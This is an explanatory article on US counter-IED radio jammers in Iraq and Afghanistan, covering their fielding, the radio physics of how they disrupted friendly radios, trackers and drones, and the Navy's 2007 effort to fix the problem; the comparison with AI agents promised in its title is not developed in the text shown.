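# Counter-IED Radio Jammers That Disrupted Friendly Military Communications, and the Comparison with AI Agents

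## Roadside bombs, jammers and the radios around them

Counter-IED jammers are radio transmitters that stop a remotely triggered bomb from receiving the signal to explode. An improvised explosive device, or IED, is a home-made bomb, and in Iraq and Afghanistan it was usually placed beside or under a road. The US military sent the first of these jammers to Afghanistan in late 2002 and to Iraq with the invasion of March 2003, and went on to buy tens of thousands. By September 2007 insurgents in Iraq had carried out more than 81,000 IED attacks, and IEDs had caused nearly two-thirds of the 3,100 American combat deaths there, according to Atkinson (2007), in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, the opening of a Washington Post series based on more than 140 interviews.

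The jammers blocked many radio-controlled bombs, but they also blocked friendly radios. That side effect is a reason to compare the jammers with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human direction. Organisations now run these agents in computer systems that other programs and people already depend on.

### How a radio signal sets off a bomb, and how a jammer stops it

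A transmitter turns electrical current into radio waves, and a receiver turns the waves that reach it back into current. The frequency of a wave is the number of times it oscillates each second. A receiver tuned to one band of frequencies largely rejects the others, which is why two pairs of radios can carry separate conversations in the same street at once. Transmitted power is the energy a transmitter puts out each second. The signal weakens as it spreads, so its strength at a receiver depends on the transmitted power, the distance, and whatever stands in between. Whether the message gets through depends on how strong the signal is compared with everything else arriving in the same band. A signal that is clear in a quiet band can be lost when a stronger transmitter is operating in that band nearby.

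Electromagnetic compatibility is the ability of electronic systems to work near one another without unacceptable interference. Each piece of equipment must keep its emissions to a level its neighbours can tolerate and keep working despite theirs. For most equipment, the unwanted emissions are stray energy, which a designer can reduce with shielding and filters without impairing the equipment's function. Compatibility is harder to achieve for a jammer because its purpose is to interfere. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5101.14E* (2025), its current policy on these devices, nevertheless requires them to be electromagnetically compatible with other systems throughout their life cycle.

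A radio-controlled IED is set off by a signal from a radio transmitter. The Department of Defense's official definition, in *DoD Directive 5101.14* (2007), is slightly broader and includes any IED that uses a radio transmitter or receiver to arm itself or to function. The bomb contains a receiver connected to an electrical firing circuit. Someone watching the road from a distance presses a button on a transmitter, often a consumer product such as a phone or a door opener. When the receiver picks up the signal, the circuit closes and the explosive detonates.

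A jammer acts on the receiving end of that chain, transmitting enough energy in the receiver's band that the receiver can no longer pick out the command. The transmitter still works, the explosive is still live, and the person with the button has no sign that anything has gone wrong. An Army official quoted in *More on Warlocks Tricks* (2004) compared the result to "a cellular phone call that does not connect". As Atkinson points out in the first part of the series, soldiers protected by a working jammer usually could not tell that anyone had attacked them. This made the devices hard to trust, and it means that evidence of their success comes mostly from statistics about bombs and very little from what crews saw.

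Jammers come in two basic designs. An active jammer, the simpler kind, transmits continuously on chosen frequencies, filling them whether or not there is a bomb nearby. A reactive jammer monitors the spectrum and transmits only when it detects a signal it is set to block; Atkinson likens it to a person in a crowded restaurant listening for one whispered word. It leaves the air quieter between transmissions, but it has to sort the signals it should block from all the others, which was very difficult in Baghdad. The military bought both kinds, ran them side by side, and called them collectively CREW, for Counter Radio-Controlled IED Electronic Warfare.

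### What else was on the air

The jammers went onto vehicles that already depended on radio. Crews talked to one another and to headquarters over vehicle radios, and soldiers on foot carried hand-held sets. Many vehicles had Blue Force Tracker, a satellite-linked system that shows commanders where friendly vehicles are. Satellite navigation receivers relied on signals that are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. Operators steered drones overhead through a radio control link. Wilson (2006) noted in *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq*, a briefing for Congress, that drones far from their control base could lose that link to interference.

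Jammers were perhaps most awkward for bomb-disposal teams, because a robot driven by radio needs a clear link in the same place where the team most wants to block radio signals. The teams used remote-controlled robots such as the Talon, which has a mechanical arm for inspecting and moving a suspected bomb. By early 2006, more than a hundred Talons were at work in Iraq and Afghanistan, and as many more were on order.

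The number of radio users was itself a problem. An analysis by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, cited by Atkinson, found American troops in Iraq trying to manage 82,000 radio frequencies, including those used by jammers. The country also had 27 million Iraqis, and the war and the looting that followed had destroyed most of its telephone lines. People turned to mobile phones, walkie-talkies, satellite phones and long-range cordless phones, with no regulator to prevent interference between them. The electromagnetic environment in Baghdad seemed to vary by neighbourhood, season and time of day. An Army logistician told Atkinson that nobody had mapped it beforehand, so the military did not know what the normal noise from taxis, doorbells and garage doors looked like.

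### From a few dozen jammers to fifty thousand

Jamming a bomb's trigger was an old idea. British forces had done it in Northern Ireland for almost twenty years (Smith, 2011, *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09*). The US Navy had worked on it in secret, mainly to protect ships in foreign ports, since a truck bomb killed 241 American troops in Beirut in 1983. In 2002, American ground forces lacked a jammer they could drive around with. Bomb squads had a stationary jammer called Citadel that protected only a few yards around it. The Secret Service and Special Operations units owned better equipment, but it was scarce and highly classified.

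The first radio-controlled bombs appeared in Afghanistan in the summer of 2002. Major General John Vines, who commanded the American task force there, told his staff he would settle for "a 30 percent solution". Navy specialists in Maryland reconfigured a jammer that had been sitting in a warehouse and named it Acorn. The first several dozen arrived in November 2002, 45 days after the request, according to Atkinson. The Navy expected Acorn to be useful for about six months, but it stayed in service for about five years, and more than 2,000 reached Afghanistan.

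Army engineers in New Jersey were meanwhile converting another old system, Shortstop. Built in 1990, it sent false signals to the fuses of incoming artillery shells so that they burst too early, and the Army had almost 300 in storage. With new computer chips and a modified amateur-radio antenna, it became Warlock Green. Five went into Iraq with the invasion force in March 2003 because planners feared that Iraqi troops had wired the southern oil wells for detonation by radio. The force found no wells rigged that way. By late summer, roadside bombs were multiplying, and the Army had deployed almost 100 Warlocks. Colonel Bruce Jette, head of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, told an engineer that August that eventually every vehicle would need a jammer.

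From 2004 the Army fielded more types of jammer as well as more jammers. Warlock Red and several rivals arrived that summer to deal with the simplest low-power triggers. One firm in New Mexico built 13 prototypes of another vehicle jammer in six weeks. The Army wanted to replace the various types with a single common model, Duke, but it was under heavy pressure to field equipment quickly and kept buying the older ones too. In January 2005 it ordered 1,440 more Warlocks. By summer 2005 the Pentagon counted 4,200 jammers in Iraq that it described as portable. However, the thousands of jammers already sent to the two wars were built only for vehicles, as Atkinson reports in the third part of the series, and soldiers on foot had nothing comparable. Warlock Blue, about the size of a walkie-talkie, was meant to fill that gap.

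Syracuse Research Corporation won the contract for the Duke jammer in June 2005 and finished the first unit in November, but further tests and adjustments delayed Duke's deployment until February 2006. It then performed so poorly in Iraq's crowded radio spectrum that officials considered scrapping it. The Marines had bought Chameleon, an active jammer from General Dynamics and a Canadian partner, as a hedge. In early 2006 coalition forces were using 14 types of jammer at once.

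| Jammer | In the field from | Numbers on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Acorn | November 2002, Afghanistan | Several dozen at first, later more than 2,000 |
| Warlock Green | March 2003, Iraq | 5 with the invasion force; 720 more ordered in January 2005 |
| Warlock Red | Summer 2004, Iraq | 720 ordered in January 2005 |
| Warlock Blue (worn by a soldier) | 2005 | Contracts for 10,000 |
| Duke (reactive) | February 2006 | 13,000 delivered by mid-2007 |
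| Chameleon (active) | Marine purchases from November 2005 | 1,000 at first, later 10,000 |
| CREW 2.1 | By April 2008, Iraq | 7,450 ordered by late 2007, of a planned 11,000 |

Most of these figures come from Atkinson. The Warlock Blue contracts appear in *Warlocks Magic Everywhere* (2006), and Smith gives the date for CREW 2.1, the second generation of the equipment.

Spending rose even faster than the count. Wilson put the total for jammers between 2003 and early 2006 at $378 million. The Pentagon then spent more than $1 billion on them in 2006, and Atkinson's total for the 14 types, as of September 2007, was more than $3 billion. Shachtman (2011) gives the largest figure in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, an article for Wired, with more than 50,000 units at a cost of over $17 billion. That is about $340,000 each, which is hard to reconcile with the contracts on record. Early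 Warlock Greens cost about $100,000 apiece, and the first CREW 2.1 order averaged a little over $70,000. The $17 billion presumably also covers development, upgrades and support. Shachtman attributes the vast majority of the 50,000 to one contractor, ITT, but Atkinson attributes 13,000 Dukes and 10,000 Chameleons to other companies. Shachtman's figures are probably the right order of magnitude, but the details are less reliable.

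JCREW, a successor family of jammers, reached what the Navy calls full operational capability in 2023, according to NAVSEA's *JCREW Counter IED Program Achieves Full Operational Capability* (2023). Its users now deploy it against drones as well as bombs.

### What the jammers achieved

In March 2005 General Richard Cody, the Army's vice chief of staff, said that jammers had contributed to a 40 percent drop in IED casualties, but warned that they were "no silver bullet". *Army Snaps Up Jammers* (2005) reported his remarks and an Army plan to buy over 8,000 jammers. Troops were also receiving better armour and training in those months, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the jammers.

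The mix of triggers is better evidence, because jammers affect how a bomb maker chooses to set off a bomb and armour does not. The simple low-power triggers that Warlock Red was built to block made up a substantial majority of radio-controlled devices in June 2004 and about 6 percent a year later, although other radio triggers took their place. In the early spring of 2006, radio still set off 70 percent of all IEDs in some areas of Iraq, and radio-controlled bombs caused more than half of American combat deaths. By that summer the radio-controlled share of all IEDs had fallen below half, and by the autumn of 2007 it was 10 percent. Smith finds that the proportion of casualties caused by radio-controlled IEDs also declined significantly between mid-2006 and late 2007.

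The military had set out to force bomb makers off radio triggers. Atkinson gives the strategy as "Put them back on the wire", meaning that bomb makers would have to run a physical wire to the bomb. In theory, soldiers could find a wire more easily, and the person triggering the bomb would have to sit closer, where a patrol might catch them. Command wires did come back, and were used in 40 percent of all bombs in 2007. Pressure plates and other triggers set off by the victim also spread, and jammers have no effect on bombs without a radio.

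IED incidents in Iraq kept rising, from about 50 a day in January 2006 to about 100 a day in 2007, counting bombs that troops found before they exploded. If radio-controlled bombs made up half of the total at the start of 2006, which is probably a low estimate, there were roughly 25 a day. By the autumn of 2007 they made up 10 percent, or roughly 10 a day, while all other kinds had risen from about 25 a day to about 90. The jammers had suppressed one way of setting off a bomb, but explosives and people willing to plant them remained plentiful.

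Casualties per bomb fell steadily as the number of bombs rose, though the most powerful buried charges were an exception and could destroy any vehicle the Army owned. American deaths from IEDs in Iraq began a sustained decline only in late 2007, and by mid-2008 they were back to their mid-2003 level. Smith is cautious about the cause of this decline, because IEDs were one weapon in a wider insurgency, and their toll would have dropped as the insurgency weakened, regardless of how well the jammers worked.

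Some later accounts are less precise. *Calming the IED Storm*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of Shachtman's article, says IEDs became "relics" across large parts of Iraq by the summer of 2007. But Atkinson counted 20,781 roadside bomb attacks in the first seven months of that year, one every fifteen minutes. "Relics" may be accurate for radio-controlled bombs or for particular districts, but not for IEDs in Iraq as a whole. The summary also says the approach did not carry over to Afghanistan, where the bombs were often so simple that they used no signal a jammer could block.

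## How a jammer blocks a friendly radio

A jammer blocks a friendly radio the same way it blocks the receiver in a bomb, by drowning out the signal each is meant to receive. Friendly radios can fail even on frequencies the jammer isn't set to block.

The U.S. Army field manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) counts any electromagnetic disturbance that degrades equipment as interference, whether or not anyone intended it. *Communications Electronic Protection*, a textbook chapter, likewise treats protection against a force's own jamming and against the enemy's as a single job. The physics is the same in both cases, but a force knows where its own jammers are and can, at least in principle, plan around them.

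### Decibels and the signal-to-jamming ratio

A radio may transmit 5 watts, while a receiver two kilometres away collects a few billionths of a watt. Engineers express such large power ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Ten decibels means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times, and 60 dB a million times. Doubling the power adds about 3 dB. Decibels let engineers add and subtract gains and losses instead of multiplying and dividing them.

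A decibel figure is a ratio, so expressing an actual power in decibels requires a reference power. The usual reference is a thousandth of a watt, written as 0 dBm. One watt is then 30 dBm, and a millionth of a watt is −30 dBm.

The signal-to-jamming ratio compares the strength of the wanted signal with that of the jamming in the same channel, both measured at the receiver. In decibels, it is the signal level minus the jamming level. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and below 0 dB the jamming is stronger. The ratio required for reception depends on the radio's design and on what it is carrying.

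Digital links tend to fail when the error rate passes a threshold. *Tactical Consequences of Radio Spectrum Out-of-Band Properties*, a Swedish Defence Research Agency paper by Stenumgaard, Fors and colleagues, gives typical limits. Voice can tolerate about one wrong bit in a hundred, while ordinary data needs fewer than one in 100,000 and demanding data fewer than one in ten million. As errors increase, a crew may therefore still be able to talk after its data link has stopped working. A partial fix can also achieve nothing if it leaves the error rate above the limit.

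Stenumgaard and colleagues consider gradual losses the hardest to deal with. An operator notices a dead link immediately and can respond, but a link that has lost part of its range seems normal until someone needs the lost range.

### Four ways to disturb a receiver

The simplest way a jammer blocks a friendly radio is by transmitting on the radio's own frequency. A receiver selects its channel with filters, which pass one band of frequencies and weaken the rest. If the jamming is inside that band, it passes through with the message, and a better filter doesn't help. The crew can switch to another frequency, if the jammer leaves one free, or move the jammer and the radio farther apart.

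Another approach is to change the jamming signal. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (Rosamilia, 2025) describes a jammer that detects the friendly transmitters in its band, then generates a signal with gaps at their frequencies. One version sets a separate interference limit for each friendly system. The depth of the gaps depends partly on how finely the jammer's electronics can reproduce the calculated signal. Rosamilia tried the method on software-defined radios, whose signals are generated by programs, but it came far too late for the jammers of 2003. It also leaves the frequencies in the gaps unjammed.

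A jammer can also block a radio on a nearby frequency, because every transmitter leaks some energy on either side of its intended channel. The leakage is weak compared with the main signal, but a receiver a few metres away can still pick up a lot of it. A filter on the radio can't remove noise that is already in the radio's channel, just as it can't remove direct jamming. The filter has to go on the jammer, where it can remove the noise before the antenna radiates it. Moving the radio to a frequency further from the jammer's also helps.

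Ordinary radios interfere with one another in the same way. Stenumgaard and colleagues simulated a convoy of three vehicles, each on a different network, with radios that hopped among 2,320 channels. The middle vehicle's radio received almost without error when the other two were silent, but its link failed when both transmitted. Coordinating the hopping patterns so that the radios always stayed at least eight channels apart restored the link, but with only 6 percent of its original range. Reducing the stray noise as well raised this to 25 percent. The vehicles had to stay about 40 metres apart to avoid the problem.

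Both interfering transmitters in that simulation complied with the US military standard for stray emissions. The standard requires most of these emissions to be at least 80 dB below the main signal, but it exempts frequencies within 5 percent of the transmitter's own. For a transmitter at 400 MHz, the exemption covers 20 MHz on each side, or 800 channels of the width used in the convoy. A jammer designed to fill a wide band would presumably interfere more than these radios did.

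A strong signal on a frequency the radio is not using can also overload the receiver's first stage, an amplifier that boosts faint signals from the antenna. A filter normally sits in front of this amplifier, but, as MITRE's *Best Practices for Designing Interference-Resilient RF Receiving Systems* (2025) explains, it generally passes the receiver's whole tuning range. A strong signal anywhere in that range therefore reaches the amplifier. An amplifier can put out only so much power, and when a strong signal pushes it towards that limit, it amplifies everything less, including the message. Engineers call this gain compression. The amplifier also adds more noise of its own, and the combined loss of sensitivity is called desensitisation.

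This was a recognised problem on military vehicles. *Electromagnetic Environmental Effects*, a collection from NSWC Dahlgren, the Navy laboratory that tested many of the jammers, describes systems "saturating the front end" of others by transmitting a great deal of energy over a wide band. Many of the affected systems used commercial parts not designed for such surroundings.

A filter can prevent overload, but it has to sit ahead of the amplifier, because later digital processing cannot recover a message that the amplifier has already distorted. In MITRE's comparison, the smallest and cheapest type of filter weakened frequencies far from the wanted one by less than 40 dB, while the best managed more than 90 dB but was much larger, heavier and more expensive. Poor installation can reduce this by 20 dB. Adding a filter to an existing radio also weakens the wanted signal somewhat, and two filters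 in a row can interact badly unless something isolates them. Many hand-held radios would need a redesign to fit a filter.

The remaining mechanism is intermodulation, in which two signals mix and create new frequencies. It happens in any component whose output is not strictly proportional to its input, such as an overloaded amplifier. Interference Technology's *Introduction to MIL-STD-461 CS103, CS104, and CS105* lists multiples of the original frequencies, as well as their sums and differences, among the results. The most troublesome products are often at twice one frequency minus the other, because these fall close to the originals. To use invented figures, signals at 410 and 420 MHz that enter an overloaded receiver produce new signals at 400 and 430 MHz. A radio tuned to 400 MHz then has interference in its channel although nobody is transmitting there. A jammer that transmits on many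 frequencies at once produces many such pairs.

The fix depends on where the mixing happens. If it happens inside the receiver, a filter ahead of the amplifier can keep the original signals out. Even a modest reduction helps a lot, because lowering both originals by 10 dB lowers this kind of product by roughly 30 dB, at least when the amplifier isn't fully overloaded. But mixing can also happen outside the radio. MITRE warns that loose, cracked or rusty bolts in an antenna can radiate intermodulation products. A filter on the radio can't stop these because they arrive on the radio's own frequency.

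| Mechanism | Filter on the radio | Change of frequency | More distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission on the same frequency | No help | Works if the jammer leaves a usable frequency free | Works, but may take kilometres |
| Noise spilling into nearby frequencies | No help; the filter must go on the jammer | Works if the new frequency is far enough away | Works |
| Overload of the first stage | Works if it sits ahead of the amplifier | Often no help, because the strong signal still gets in | Works |
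| Two signals mixing | Works if the mixing is inside the radio | Usually works, if the new frequency is clear of other products | Works, and quickly |

### A worked example

How much distance is needed can be estimated from the free-space loss, which is the weakening of a signal as it spreads out with nothing in its way:

loss in dB = 32.45 + 20 log10(frequency in MHz) + 20 log10(distance in km)

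The current international version, in the ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024), rounds the constant to 32.4 and assumes antennas that radiate equally in all directions. Doubling the distance adds 6 dB of loss, and multiplying it by ten adds 20 dB. Loss therefore builds up fastest near the transmitter, and going from 3 metres to 30 metres adds as much as going from 3 kilometres to 30 kilometres.

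The figures in this example are invented. A crew is listening at 400 MHz to a 5-watt radio 2 km away, while a 10-watt jammer operates 3 metres from the crew's antenna. The jammer transmits on a different frequency, which weakens its effect in the crew's channel by 60 dB. The table lists this reduction as "rejection". The two frequencies are close enough that the same loss formula works for both. The table also shows the effect of the jammer at 50 metres.

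| | Radio at 2 km | Jammer at 3 m | Jammer at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitted power | 37.0 dBm | 40.0 dBm | 40.0 dBm |
| Free-space loss | 90.5 dB | 34.0 dB | 58.5 dB |
| Power arriving | −53.5 dBm | +6.0 dBm | −18.5 dBm |
| After 60 dB of rejection | not applicable | −54.0 dBm | −78.5 dBm |
| Signal-to-jamming ratio before rejection | not applicable | −59.5 dB | −35.0 dB |
| Signal-to-jamming ratio after rejection | not applicable | +0.5 dB | +25.0 dB |

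In a quiet band, −53.5 dBm is an excellent signal, more than 70 dB above the thermal noise in a typical 25 kHz voice channel, which is around −130 dBm. But the signal from a jammer 3 metres away is almost 900,000 times stronger than the message. Even after a millionfold reduction, the two are about equal, and most radios would have trouble receiving the message. At 50 metres, with the same reduction, the jammer's signal is 25 dB below the message and the link should work.

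If the jammer were on the same frequency, the receiver could not reject any of its signal, and only distance would weaken it. The jammer would have to be 2.8 km away, farther than the radio the crew is trying to hear, for its signal to arrive even as weak as the message.

The example also shows how much range the crew loses. Suppose the radio needs a signal-to-jamming ratio of 10 dB. With the jammer 3 metres away, the ratio is only 0.5 dB, so the signal has to arrive 9.5 dB stronger. To achieve that, the distant radio would have to come within about 670 metres. The crew has lost two-thirds of a 2 km range, although the radio still works well with nearby vehicles.

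The 60 dB figure could mean that the noise the jammer leaks into the crew's channel is 60 dB below its main signal, in which case no change to the crew's own radio would help. It could also mean that the radio's filters weaken a jammer on another frequency by 60 dB. If those filters come after the first amplifier, the amplifier still receives the full +6 dBm. MITRE mentions a modern amplifier notable for handling strong signals, and the amplifier's published figures imply that it begins to compress at an input of about 0.5 dBm. The jammer in the example would overload even that amplifier, so the calculated ratio of +0.5 dB would be too optimistic.

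### What real ground and vehicles change

Free space is an idealisation, defined by the ITU as a perfect vacuum extending without limit in every direction. On a road, a receiver close to the ground picks up one wave directly from the transmitter and another reflected off the surface. The waves reinforce each other when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive out of step. According to the U.S. Army manual, the waves tend to cancel when both antennas are near the ground.

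This cancellation weakens a distant radio's signal much more than a nearby jammer's. For long paths over flat ground, a standard approximation of the loss in dB is 40 log10(distance in metres) minus 20 log10(the product of the two antenna heights in metres). With both antennas 2 metres up, the loss over 2 km is about 120 dB, not 90.5 dB, and the message arrives at about −83 dBm. At 50 metres there is little cancellation, so the jammer's strength stays close to the free-space figure and is still about −78.5 dBm after rejection. The message is now 4.5 dB weaker than the jamming instead of 25 dB stronger, so the link that should have worked with the jammer 50 metres away probably fails.

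Free-space calculations tend to overestimate how well a friendly radio link will work in a convoy. The size of the error depends on the site. A hill between the crew and the distant radio further weakens the incoming signal, though some of it bends round the edge, more so at lower frequencies. Buildings may block the jammer's signal or reflect it towards the crew. Rain and vegetation absorb some of the signal at certain frequencies.

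The vehicle matters most over the shortest distances. Its metal body can shield one antenna from another or reflect extra energy towards it, and over a few metres either effect may be large. The loss formula also becomes unreliable very close to an antenna, where the field does not yet behave as a simple spreading wave. At 400 MHz the wavelength is 75 centimetres, so 3 metres is only four wavelengths. The +6 dBm in the example is a reasonable estimate, but only a measurement on the actual vehicle would give the true value.

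### Why one vehicle is the worst case

Distance between the jammer and the radio helps against all four mechanisms, but a single vehicle has almost no room for it. In free space, the signal from a jammer 3 metres away is about 24 dB stronger, or nearly 300 times as powerful, as the signal from an identical jammer 50 metres away in the next vehicle. Halving the 3 metres, as a crowded roof may require, adds another 6 dB.

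The U.S. Army manual lists four ways to resolve interference: change frequency, use terrain as a screen, use directional antennas, or move the transmitters and receivers. Terrain cannot screen two antennas on the same roof from each other, and moving them gains only a metre or two. Directional antennas suit a link between two fixed points, but *Communications Electronic Protection* points out that combat radios usually need antennas that work in all directions, because each radio serves several moving receivers. Changing frequency helps little against a wideband jammer.

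Navy engineers found the situation familiar because warships have carried many transmitters and sensitive receivers close together for decades. In the NSWC Dahlgren collection, Larsen, Mearns and Pitts call the ground vehicle "a ship on wheels" and say that the traditional method of keeping systems apart had proved ineffective on these vehicles. The comparison holds for crowding, but Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory points out in J.R. Wilson's *The puzzle of RF co-site interference*, a military electronics magazine article, that a ship has more room and the Navy controls where every antenna on it goes. The Army depends on how its soldiers and vehicles happen to be spaced at the moment, and how well signals travel varies with the place.

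John Franklin, an Army interference engineer, told J.R. Wilson that some systems could not run at the same time on the same platform. Engineers could sometimes favour one system over another, but users disagreed about which mattered most. On a vehicle with a jammer, this means choosing between protection from a bomb and the ability to call for help, whatever the antenna layout.

Engineers have technical alternatives to distance. A BAE Systems paper presented at a 2010 symposium, *Systems Approach to Ground Vehicle Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2024), proposed combining better antenna placement with cancellation to reduce broadband interference from electronic-warfare equipment on the same vehicle. In cancellation, a circuit subtracts the interfering signal before it can overload the receiver. The subtraction has to be extremely accurate to help much. Removing 99 percent of the jammer's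 power reduces the interference by only 20 dB, and the example above needed a reduction of more than 60 dB.

Interference is easier to trace when its source is close. The U.S. Army manual advises operators to move the receiving antenna slightly and see whether the interference changes. If the source is 3 metres away, doubling the distance to 6 metres lowers the interference by about 6 dB. If the source is 3 km away, the same 3-metre move changes almost nothing, which may point to enemy jamming. The manual also warns that crews, knowing CREW devices are jammers, may blame one too quickly when the real cause is a faulty radio or an operator's mistake. Field reports that a jammer knocked out a radio need the same caution unless someone checked the cause.

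### How a friendly radio disturbs the jammer

A reactive jammer contains a receiver, which nearby radios can disturb in all the ways described above. If the hypothetical 5-watt radio were mounted 3 metres from such a jammer, its signal would reach the receiver at about +3 dBm, enough to overload the amplifier MITRE mentions. While the friendly radio transmits, the jammer may be unable to detect a much weaker signal on another frequency.

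*A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) describes a similar failure in civilian networks. Fading or an obstacle may weaken the signal a jammer is meant to detect before it reaches the jammer, which then stays silent. A jammer overloaded by a friendly transmitter also stays silent, even though the signal is no weaker.

The radio can also trigger the jammer. *Cooperative Speed Estimation of an RF Jammer in Wireless Vehicular Networks* (2020), a study of civilian vehicle networks, models a reactive jammer that starts transmitting when the energy it senses passes −75 dBm. A friendly signal arriving at +3 dBm is 78 dB above that threshold. A jammer this simple would block its own crew's message and might have less time or power left for the signal it was meant to stop. Military jammers are supposed to sort signals by type, so they should do better, but how much better depends on how closely friendly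 signals resemble the ones to be blocked.

Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. The study's threshold of −75 dBm was a compromise between sensitivity and false detections. At a higher threshold, the jammer would ignore more of the friendly traffic, but also more of the weak signals it is meant to block. A lower threshold would cause more false detections. Another jammer nearby makes the choice harder, because its transmissions may also be detected as signals to block.

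A crew is more likely to notice when a jammer blocks its radio than when its radio interferes with the jammer. If the radio stops working, the crew at least has a chance to find out why. If the radio stops the jammer from detecting signals, the crew will probably not notice, because crews usually could not tell when a jammer was working. Active jammers avoid this failure because they do not have to detect anything before they transmit.

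## What the jammers disrupted among friendly forces

Electronic fratricide occurs when a force's jamming disrupts its own electronic systems. Soldiers normally use "fratricide" to mean killing someone on their own side by mistake. By early 2007, the word appeared in new Pentagon doctrine, in a warning about "spectrum fratricide on friendly communications", as Route Fifty reported in *DOD issues electronic-warfare doctrine* (2007).

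Enemy jamming can disrupt a receiver in the same way. A force can switch off its own jammer, unlike the enemy's, but it then loses the jammer's protection against bombs. Most of what a jammer transmits is intentional, unlike the interference from ordinary equipment. However, jammers also leak energy unintentionally into neighbouring bands, so part of their effect on friendly radios was ordinary interference from a very strong source.

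Some failures that crews blamed on jammers probably had other causes. About 150,000 coalition troops were transmitting in Iraq, some with old Warsaw Pact electronics, and the mix of signals changed whenever a new contingent arrived (Atkinson, 2007, *If you don't go after the network*, the last part of the Washington Post series).

### Radios, trackers and drones

Complaints about radios grew over the winter of 2004–05, as more jammers reached Iraq. Soldiers said the jammers sometimes blocked their transmissions, according to *There was a two-year learning curve* (Atkinson, 2007). Rear Admiral Arch Macy, who commanded the Naval Surface Warfare Center, confirmed that jammers had interfered with VHF radios, a common military type, and with other equipment. He said this happened more often than was acceptable, and that the acceptable level was "almost zero."

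Stu Timerman, who directed the Army's Spectrum Management Office, said in Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up* that "a jammer's whole purpose in life is to reap havoc." The article lists the radio networks that connected convoys among the systems that jammers disrupted. Timerman defended the Army's decision by saying that soldiers had been dying in large numbers and it had needed to get something into the field. By the time of the interview, he thought better jammers and procedures had improved matters.

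The interference may have been milder at first. Marine Lieutenant General James Mattis told Congress in 2005 that troops had initially kept jammer power low enough for their radios to work, according to the USA Today report *Bomb jamming also zaps radio signals* (Vanden Brook, 2007). Countering later threats required more powerful jammers. Lowering the power also shrinks the protected area. In free space, cutting a jammer to a quarter of its power halves the distance at which it can block a trigger signal of a given strength, but it reduces interference with a radio on the same vehicle by only 6 dB, and such a radio may need a reduction of 60 dB or more.

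It was also hard to keep communications and jamming on separate bands. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity, told Vanden Brook that any frequency troops could use to communicate could also be used to set off a bomb. Pike also expected that doubling the number of combat troops would double the problem. That estimate is probably too low for a crowded district, because ten transmitters within range of one another form 45 pairs that might interfere, and twenty form 190.

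Blue Force Tracker, the satellite-linked map of friendly vehicles, also failed. Both the soldiers' complaints and Macy's account mention it, and Government Executive's *Mixed Signals*, published in March 2007, says jamming disrupted it "to the point of complete loss". If a crew's voice radio failed at the same time, headquarters would not know where the crew was or that it needed help. Commanders looking at an incomplete map might also mistake friendly vehicles for hostile ones, although none of these accounts describes friendly fire that began that way.

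There is good evidence that jammers disrupted drones, but poor evidence that they caused crashes. Atkinson and Urgent Communications both report that jammers broke the radio links used to control drones. Government Executive also reports that interference with signals from ground control stations caused some drones over Baghdad to crash, but it gives no number, date or type of aircraft, and names no source. Losing the link doesn't always make a drone crash, because many can circle or fly home on their own until contact returns.

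Drones also crashed for other reasons. In a 2004 surveillance operation on the road south of Balad, eight of the 14 Mako drones crashed in under three months, and Atkinson does not connect those losses with jamming. Because crashes were so common, showing that a jammer had brought down a particular drone would require an investigation of that aircraft. It is plausible that jamming caused some crashes, but this has not been established.

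Nearby jammers must also have put the control links of bomb-disposal robots at risk, and some robots probably lost contact with their operators, but Macy and Timerman did not mention robots in their published remarks.

The jammers were meant to block several kinds of device, including the phones that Iraqi civilians used. Disrupting those phones was not electronic fratricide, because they did not belong to the force. A retired Navy captain told Atkinson that the Marines' Chameleon worked by "blasting away, locking up everything". An Iraqi making a call as a convoy using it drove past would probably have lost the connection until the convoy was out of range. The harm to someone trying to reach a doctor, for example, would be hard to reconstruct now.

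Some disruption of civilian phones was deliberate and did not involve jammers. An Army effort to encourage less conventional tactics suggested that commanders shut down microwave towers before entering a dangerous district. This would have prevented bomb makers from using mobile phones there, but residents would also have lost service.

### The Navy's request of January 2007

The clearest official description of the problem is in a January 2007 request to industry from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which managed the jammer programme for all the services. NAVSEA stated that jammers could cause the "loss of all communications" from tactical radios on the same vehicle or nearby, according to Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq*.

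The request also described the reverse effect, in which radios in use could interfere with the jammers and make them "ineffective". This made the problem worse than a simple trade of communication for protection, because a crew that managed to talk through the jamming might be weakening its own jammer.

NAVSEA wanted a device that would let jammers and radios work at the same time in the same vehicle. The device could weigh no more than five pounds, a demanding limit because the most effective filters tend to be the largest and heaviest. It had to protect vehicle and backpack radios in three frequency bands, along with satellite radios, Blue Force Tracker, the Movement Tracking System used for supply vehicles, and satellite navigation receivers. Route Fifty's list does not include the control links of drones and robots. Vanden Brook dates the Pentagon's notice to 4 January, calls it urgent,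 and describes it as a search for a new radio system that jammers could not affect. Route Fifty's more detailed account suggests that an addition to existing radios would have been enough.

The Pentagon already knew about the problem. John Grimes, its chief information officer, had told a military conference the month before that running the jammers without knocking out tactical radios was a real challenge. That same month, while the military was still looking for a way to run jammers beside its radios, NAVSEA had awarded BAE Systems a $79.5 million contract for 3,800 more jammers, for soldiers to wear.

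The request establishes that the interference happened and could be total, because the office responsible for the jammers had little reason to invent a fault in them. But "can cause" describes the worst outcome, and the request as reported does not include how often crews experienced it. The request also lists equipment to protect, rather than equipment known to have failed. The inclusion of satellite navigation, for example, does not by itself show that jammers had stopped navigation receivers from working in Iraq.

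### "Jam or talk"

An electrical engineer who had worked as a contractor in both wars told Atkinson that for patrol leaders, "it was either jam or talk". Paige Atkins, who directed the Pentagon's new Defense Spectrum Organization, told Government Executive that a commander might have to choose among calling for air support by radio, operating a radar and running a jammer, and that some had already faced that choice.

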